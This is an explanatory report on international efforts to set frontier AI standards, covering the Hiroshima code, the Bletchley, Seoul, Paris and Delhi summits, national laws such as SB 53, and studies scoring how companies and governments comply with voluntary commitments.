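# Trusted-nation alliances and international standards for frontier AI after the 2026 G7 summit

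## What an international AI standard is and what makes one binding

An international AI standard is a specification, shared by several countries, of what AI developers must do or measure, such as how to test a model for a particular danger or what to record about the result. A standard is binding only if a law, contract or treaty makes it so. In June 2026, at the G7 summit in Evian, France, heads of AI companies asked governments to set such standards jointly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "a U.S.-led standards body", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Six months later, no binding agreement had followed.

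These standards concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so lawmakers define them by something they can measure. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The US federal government instead uses a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra duties or consultations begin. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) finds that its hacking abilities exceed a set level on a classified benchmark. A developer can count operations before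 anyone tests the model, but a model trained with less computing may be just as dangerous. Testing a model's abilities measures the danger more directly, provided that people trust the test.

Most companies that build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, have their headquarters in the United States, though Google runs its DeepMind laboratory from London. China has the other large group, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, and France has Mistral. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, while the G7 leaders were meeting in Evian. The US government's testing centre has since assessed it, according to the centre's page at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence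 (CAISSI)*. A rule that only G7 countries adopt does not constrain the developer of such a model unless that developer wants customers in those countries.

The G7 has no legal powers. It is an informal forum of seven states (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the European Union also takes part. It has no secretariat, as the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *G7* notes. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* attributes the influence of G7 decisions to the members' combined political and economic weight, which leads other countries and organisations to use those decisions as a guide. G7 leaders can announce an AI standard together, but the G7 cannot legislate one, inspect a laboratory or fine a company. Those actions have to come from the members' own parliaments and regulators, or from a body they set up for the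 purpose, as they did against money laundering in 1989.

### One requirement in four instruments

Suppose governments want developers to test every frontier model before release for dangerous cyber abilities, such as breaking into computers without human help. They could put this in any of four kinds of text.

| Instrument | The requirement as it might read | Who owes what to whom | After a breach |
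|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments agree that developers should test models for cyber abilities before release | Governments make each other a political promise; nobody has a legal duty | Criticism and some loss of credibility |
| Technical standard | To test for cyber abilities, set up, run and report the test as follows | Nobody owes anything until a law, contract or treaty requires the standard | A developer that ignores it cannot honestly claim to conform to it |
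| National law | A developer shall test each frontier model before releasing it | The developer owes the test to the state | A fine, or an order to keep the model off the market |
| Treaty | Each party shall ensure that developers on its territory test before release | Each state owes the other parties a working national rule | A complaint or formal dispute between states |

Of these, only the treaty is a binding agreement, meaning one that states are legally obliged to keep. A company's duty under one country's statute is a national legal duty, which that country can repeal on its own. The EU's AI Act is in the same row as national law, even though 27 states share it, because it applies to companies directly.

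A declaration is a political statement by governments that creates no legal duty. Officials and journalists can still hold a government to it, but a developer that skipped a test the declaration called for would not have broken any promise of its own.

The International Trade Centre's *International standards* defines a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved, by consensus, for common and repeated use. Following a standard is normally voluntary, and it becomes a technical regulation only when a regulatory authority refers to it. A draft that NIST released in January 2026 illustrates what such a document might contain. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. These details matter because two laboratories that give the same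 model different tools, or a different number of attempts at a hacking task, can reach quite different conclusions about what it can do.

A contract can make a standard binding on the parties that sign it. According to NIST, the US testing centre has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation during procurement. If a purchase contract required a cyber-testing standard, a supplier that skipped the test would breach the contract, and the customer could refuse the product.

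California's SB 53 is a US law that binds AI companies. A company that fails to comply could face fines of $1 million per violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the catastrophic risks the law covers include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention. The law works mainly through disclosure, however. Developers must publish how they handle such risks, but they design the test themselves.

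Executive Order 14409 is much closer to the cyber test, but it binds only officials. President Trump gave several agencies 60 days to build the classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework, under which developers could give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Under the text in the Federal Register, the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, so a developer that declines has breached nothing. The White House had finalised the framework by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

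Secrecy makes this test harder to turn into an international standard. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside party equipped to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the process while cleared agencies keep the final decision. A classified benchmark also does not fit the International Trade Centre's definition of a standard, because outsiders can neither agree to it nor apply it, and allied parliaments cannot write into law a test they have not seen.

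No treaty yet contains the testing clause in the table. Drafters could borrow its wording from the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which has long used the formula "Members shall ensure". This formula places the duty on states, which then have to make their own regulators and companies comply. A state with a grievance can also use dispute settlement, which UNCTAD's training course on the agreement, *Technical Barriers to Trade*, covers in one section. The testing clause would not bind the developer until its own government passed a law.

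### Three routes from words to obligation

Most standards are voluntary, so Brookings is wrong to argue that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". But it does seem right that a voluntary standard has only the effect of a suggestion. Governments have three main ways to make a standard binding.

A treaty is one way to make an international AI standard binding. States negotiate a text, ratify it and pass laws to carry it out. No party can then quietly drop the rule, because the others have a legal claim against it. But treaties take a long time to make, and AI tests become outdated quickly. Negotiators could put only the duty to test in the treaty and leave the method to a technical standard that experts revise.

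Governments can also each write the same standard into national law without a treaty. The European Union has done this among its own members for decades. The European Commission asks the recognised standards bodies for a standard that fits a given law, they draft it, and the Commission reviews it. If the Commission approves the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity" under EU law, which means that public authorities must prove the company has broken the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company may comply in some other way, but it must then show that it meets the law's requirements.

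Separate legislatures can arrive at matching rules without any such machinery. New York passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Its definitions, obligations and penalties initially differed greatly from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two laws largely into line, according to *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus across several laws and bills that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, their written plans for handling severe risks. This kind of convergence is quick and takes little effort, but it is also easy to undo because New York has no obligation to keep its law aligned with California's.

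The remaining way to make a standard binding is to require developers to meet it before they can sell in a market. This overlaps with national law, and the AI Act is an example of both, but it reaches further because it binds foreign developers whose own governments have not agreed to any standard. Its force depends on how much a developer wants the market, so a small country that demands an expensive test may not get the model.

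Trade law sets some limits on this. Under the WTO agreement, a technical regulation must treat imported products no less favourably than domestic ones and must not create unnecessary obstacles to trade. A group of countries that required Chinese developers to take the cyber test but exempted its own would invite a complaint. It is uncertain how far the agreement would apply, though, because it covers products, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service.

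### Who writes the standards and who runs the tests

The main international forum for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to ISO, the committee dates from 2017 and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Its members are national standards bodies, and its membership is much wider than the G7's. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reported that organisers expected more than 35 of these bodies, including the American and Chinese ones, at the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore. A coalition of like-minded governments would therefore operate alongside an existing forum that includes China.

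That forum has not yet finished a standard for the test in the table. In November 2025 it published a specification, which ISO (2025) describes as risk-based, that applies existing software-testing standards to AI systems. Singapore's proposed specification for assessing text-generating systems was still a working draft in June 2026. According to ISO, it is meant to cover safety and include red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

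In Europe, three recognised bodies write standards: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee in 2021, and the European Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The drafts ran late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. One was to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed texts. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 of the committee's documents as published, including a quality management standard written for the AI Act, and 35 as under development.

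Part of the delay comes from the nature of AI. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out that AI systems depend on data and can respond differently to the same input. People writing a standard for steel bolts face neither problem. Existing international standards do not always help either. The Commission judged that ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, did not match what the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

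The gap is larger for frontier models because the European standards now in preparation concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends on what a system is for. General-purpose models have separate obligations under the AI Act. A voluntary code of practice helps companies meet them, but following it does not give companies the presumption of conformity. A frontier cyber test therefore cannot yet become close to obligatory in the way a European standard can.

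NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It also houses the American AI safety institute. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, though several have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute. The American one was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. Its current name, CAISSI, replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers.

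These institutes carry out independent evaluation, the testing of a model by qualified people outside the company that built it. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see everything the model can do, including tasks the safeguards would normally block. The testing depends on voluntary agreements, and a company that withheld a model would not break any law.

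An institute's strength also depends on how much its government supports it. The American centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press found in a November report that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). According to NIST, the centre's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and working for US dominance of international standards. An ally that relied on its test results would therefore be relying on a body with an interest in how that ally regulates.

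Regulatory sovereignty is a state's power to make and enforce its own rules for AI on its territory. Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to obtain and run advanced AI without another state's permission, which a state can lack even if it is free to write its own AI laws.

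## 2023 to 2024: the first declarations and company commitments

Frontier AI developers made their first joint promises to a single government in July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. They agreed, among other things, to let staff and outsiders red-team their models, share information about dangers with governments and each other, and protect their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The White House created no penalty for ignoring the commitments and no way to check compliance. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments.

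### The G7's Hiroshima code

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process at their May 2023 summit in Japan. They published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023).

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published almost three years before the Evian summit, lists 11 voluntary actions. The first is very close to the cyber test used as an example above. It asks developers to test their models before release, with both internal and independent external testers, and to pay attention to "offensive cyber capabilities". It also asks them to check whether models can copy themselves or help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other actions include publishing red-teaming results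 for significant new releases, securing model weights and contributing to international technical standards.

The code does not describe how to run any of these tests. It states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it sets no capability threshold and does not specify who decides whether a risk is substantial. It also allows jurisdictions to implement the actions in their own ways. This flexibility probably made agreement easier among governments with very different plans for AI law, but American, Japanese and European versions of the same test could all follow the code and give different results for the same model.

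The G7 promised to develop monitoring tools for its Hiroshima AI code of conduct, but this took more than a year. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies voluntarily answer its 39 questions, which are grouped into seven sections (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). The OECD publishes the answers. Taking part does not mean a company has been endorsed or certified (CADE, *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*).

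### Bletchley: agreement about the danger

Two days after the G7 published its code, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

Despite its varied backers, the declaration is quite specific about what could go wrong. It warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control, and it expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also says that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

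The governments promised much less about their own conduct. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each agreed to develop policies suited to its own circumstances and laws. They set no threshold, created no organisation and set no deadline beyond meeting again in 2024. The text does not mention military uses of AI. Still, the United States and China had signed the same description of the danger, which later negotiators could use as a starting point.

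A smaller group met on the second day of the first summit to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States), the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral, but not China. So the summit included China in its forum for describing risks but not in its forum for discussing access to models. The "coalition of trusted nations" that companies proposed in 2026 looks a lot like this smaller group.

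### Seoul: companies write their own thresholds

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most demanding of these voluntary texts, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to them, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included the main American developers, France's Mistral, two Emirati organisations and China's Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20.

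Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company's framework should provide for assessing a model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. The company should define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how it chose them. It should also describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below each threshold, and what it will do if they fall short. In the extreme case, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

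The company that has to keep that last promise also sets the threshold, runs the assessment and judges whether the safeguards suffice. Governments contribute "as appropriate". Companies must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company could comply by saying that none do. Companies may withhold information from the public if it is commercially sensitive enough, though they should share it with trusted actors such as their home governments.

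*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the commitments for not covering internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Much of the risk might come from internal deployment if developers use their models to build the next ones. The post also notes that the commitments do not settle where the thresholds lie or whether safeguards are sufficient, and it calls these questions crucial but hard to write commitments about.

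Governments tried to fill part of this gap on the second day of the summit, when 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The signatories agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier models, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

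Companies were still using their own thresholds in December 2025, when the non-profit evaluator METR updated its comparison of their policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). According to the comparison, Anthropic's threshold is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's is a model that gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is a model whose help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A model could cross one of these thresholds without crossing another. To set a common threshold, governments would have to agree on whom the model is helping, what it is being compared with and how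 much harm counts.

The Seoul summit also led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. At the summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union had attached a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science to their Seoul Declaration. The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and they have since renamed it. China was again absent. The network lets government testers compare methods, a step that any shared threshold would require.

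### A binding treaty with one ratification

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The Council describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026). Comparing it with promises like those made at Seoul is a good way to test what legal force adds.

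States that join the convention must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to uphold principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and maintain ways to assess and reduce risks. These obligations are not specific to frontier models, and the convention neither sets a capability threshold nor requires testing of a model's ability to hack.

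The convention's exemptions matter a great deal for frontier AI. A state does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. The United States could easily place the NSA's classified hacking benchmark under the security exemption.

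The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state must address the risks but may choose how, and it files a declaration of its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three of these declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, and the European Union will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine will instead take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify.

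Because of the EU's choice, the treaty gives developers selling in Europe no new duties beyond those they already have under the AI Act. At present the EU can weaken or repeal the act as it likes. Once the convention is in force, the EU will owe the other parties some working set of rules for private companies, so if it repealed the act it would have to replace it. The gain over a declaration is real but modest, because the obligation is so general that much weaker rules might satisfy it.

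That gain is still hypothetical because the convention has not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and the Dutch Treaty Database showed no other ratifications on 23 October. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, the day the Evian summit opened. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed but not ratified the convention, so they have no obligation to carry out its terms. China has not signed.

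### How well companies and governments have complied

The White House commitments are the easiest to score because they are the oldest and all the signatories made the same ones. Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%.

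Companies did worst at protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met two-thirds of the indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure can be right, because the average would be below 21% even if all five companies that scored above zero had met two-thirds of the indicators.

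A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence that a company protected its model weights. The company may still have protected them, since sensible security teams publish little about their defences. The companies had promised to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they had no models that produce either.

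Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through their agreements with the American AI safety institute. Google DeepMind has since signed such an agreement. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, but a company that wants customers would do that anyway.

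Nobody has published comparable scores for the Hiroshima code, and few companies have reported on it. The OECD had received 24 reports by late November 2025, according to Bogen and colleagues, and only 25 by 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Of the first 24, nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. None came from France, Italy or Britain, which are also G7 members.

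Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Many described their red teaming but rarely gave figures that would help a reader judge whether it worked. The form was partly to blame, because many of its questions cover whether an organisation does something but not exactly what it does.

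Scoring the reports might put pressure on weaker companies, but it might also discourage them from participating. When researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and proposed a ranking, the proposal met objections. The OECD has instead tried to widen participation. Version 2.0 of the framework invites more kinds of organisations to report, and reports received by 1 September 2026 will inform the OECD's next analysis, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Reports from a more varied group will probably be harder to compare.

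Governments score much higher than companies on compliance with their commitments. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), John Kirton of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto puts G7 members' compliance with their AI and quantum computing commitments at 74%. Compliance with the AI, quantum and digital commitments that leaders made at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025 is 91%, with the United States at 84%.

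These percentages are not comparable with the company scores. The group normally gives a government +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure, then converts the average to a percentage. A government that partly kept every promise would therefore get 50%. The scores also depend on how demanding the promises were, and a pledge to support research or continue a dialogue is easy to keep. A score of 91% shows that G7 members tend to do what they say at summits, but not that they would comply with a more demanding rule, such as keeping a popular American model off their markets until it had passed a test.

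Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by December 2025, ten months after the original deadline. Six had published none: Mistral, Inflection, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

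A company's framework may not contain what the company promised. METR recorded which frameworks include capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment or development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same 12 companies' frameworks on which risk-management practices they describe, not on how well designed those practices are. The table combines METR's findings with these scores.

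| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Overall score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
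| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the 20 signatories had a framework with all three elements. A framework without a capability threshold may still comply, because the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. The lack of a condition for halting is harder to excuse, because the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain.

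The low percentages in the last column measure performance against an aspirational benchmark, not compliance with the Seoul commitments. Stelling and colleagues, who describe the benchmark that way, adapted its 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave the first score on each criterion and two others reviewed it. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not simply the result of unachievable criteria.

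The ranking has several limitations. SaferAI, which produced the study, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study's criteria also reward explicit promises, which put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic has replaced the version of its policy that the study graded. And because the study grades documents, a detailed policy would score well even if nobody followed it, and careful engineering would not make up for a vague one.

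xAI shows how a company can depart from what it has written. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its draft framework committed it to sharing them. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber tests. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may change their approach if they explain why in public. Stelling and colleagues found several cases in which companies had weakened a commitment without a clear justification.

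National law has since given these documents some force. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to supply a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 allows fines for companies that violate their own frameworks, and it requires those frameworks to cover internal deployment, a gap that critics noticed at Seoul. But Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for significant decisions like pausing development. Such wording would make it hard to prove that a company had violated its framework.

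## 2025 to spring 2026: the shared position breaks up

France hosted the third AI summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Law Gazette reported that sixty national governments, including China's, signed the closing statement, along with the European Union and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused. Britain had started the summit series at Bletchley, and most frontier developers are American, so governments could hardly base frontier standards on a statement both countries had rejected.

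The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI. Its signatories pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. They wanted to narrow digital divides and make AI sustainable. Safety was now one item in a long list of qualities they wanted AI to have.

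### Opposite reasons for refusing

The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement but found it too weak. Baroness Twycross, a minister, repeated the objection in a July 2025 letter to another member of the House of Lords. She wrote that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security (Twycross, 2025). Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on cybersecurity and sustainability. The BBC reported that Downing Street denied it was following the Trump administration.

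The US government declined to give its reasons. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh relays two unofficial explanations in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. The Times reported during the summit that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk (the possibility that AI destroys humanity), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Many people also suspected that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. Both explanations fit the outcome, since the organisers kept "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the statement's title, but the first rests on one press report and the second on speculation.

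Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit is better evidence of what the administration wanted. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He complained about the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. The German broadcaster DW reported that he also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

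Vance said that America wanted partners and called for international regulatory regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it. President Macron defended rules but also favoured cutting red tape, so France and the United States were closer than their speeches suggested. They still disagreed about whether Europe could regulate American companies, and would have to settle that question in any shared standard.

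The summit also gave little room to the work begun at Bletchley and Seoul. Participants had to present companies' safety frameworks at hastily organised events in hotels around the city, according to RUSI. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that governments should deal with the most serious risks separately instead of trying to steer the summits back to safety. He proposed that the British and American institutes test frontier models together and later bring in other allies with advanced AI. He expected the United States to accept this more easily because it would need no broad regulation. His proposal is close to the coalition that companies proposed at Evian 16 months later, although he also wanted countries such as Singapore to help build a common understanding with China.

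### Kananaskis: the G7 turns to adoption

The G7 leaders agreed on an AI text at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, but left out the subject that had divided the Paris summit. The G7 (2025) leaders' statement on "AI for Prosperity" is almost entirely about getting more people to use AI. It contains plans to speed up adoption in public services, a roadmap for small and medium-sized businesses, a promise of a work plan on AI and energy, and support for developing countries. The word "risks" appears once, where the leaders acknowledge that developing countries fear disruption and exclusion.

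At Kananaskis, the leaders kept the Hiroshima code but changed its main purpose. In 2023 that had been to make developers find and reduce the dangers of advanced models. The leaders now planned to turn the code's principles into tools for small businesses, so that customers would trust AI and companies would find new markets. They also promised to raise awareness of the OECD's reporting framework. They did not propose to make the code more demanding or to check what companies reported.

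Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, called the near-absence of frontier AI governance a notable omission, given the G7's earlier role. The leaders were still interested in technology. Digital matters made up 47% of all the commitments in their declarations, according to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. But many of the AI commitments were easy to keep. Later in 2025, for example, the G7's digital ministers reported that they had held workshops on AI in government and were developing a catalogue of shareable tools. Such commitments partly explain the G7's high compliance score for Kananaskis.

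### Delhi: almost everyone signs

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in the series held in the Global South, and India admitted 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed the summit's declaration by 24 February. They included every G7 member, China, Russia and the European Union.

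The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing resources. Under each theme, the signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary project. The project closest to a frontier standard is the Trusted AI Commons, an optional shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that any country can adapt.

The wording of the three summit texts shows how far the emphasis had moved.

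| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main message about AI | It could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | It should be "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" | Its wide adoption has "unprecedented potential" for development |
| Place of safety | The central subject; developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" | One of several desirable qualities | A short passage on security and trust, which endorses "industry-led voluntary measures" |
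| United States | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Britain | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| China | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the Delhi declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times. Governments that had described AI as a shared danger in 2023 now described it as a shared opportunity. Brookings attributes the shift to a widespread desire to benefit from AI and a fear of being excluded by economic and regulatory barriers or by systems that do not fit local needs. A country with few data centres may reasonably care more about getting useful AI than about who tests the most capable models. But the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for frontier standards, because the signatories did not have to take a position on them.

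Britain's signature also casts some doubt on its explanation for refusing to sign in Paris. It had said the Paris statement was too weak on national security, but the Delhi declaration was hardly stronger. Britain may have signed in Delhi because the text made smaller claims about global governance, so its vagueness mattered less, or because the United States was signing this time. The second reason seems at least as likely to me, but neither government has confirmed it.

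The United States still opposed binding rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation and told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that focusing on speculative risks entrenches established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Brookings suggests that the US signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is probably right, but the declaration also suited an administration that had come to Delhi to sell American technology.

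Kratsios presented those sales as a route to sovereignty. Under the American AI Exports Program, other countries would build on American chips, data centres and models, with help from US development lenders and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American companies and the infrastructure they would supply. This is true of a data centre or an open-weight model that a country runs itself, but much less true of the most capable American models. Their developers keep the weights and can withdraw access, so a country that relied on those models would not have technological sovereignty.

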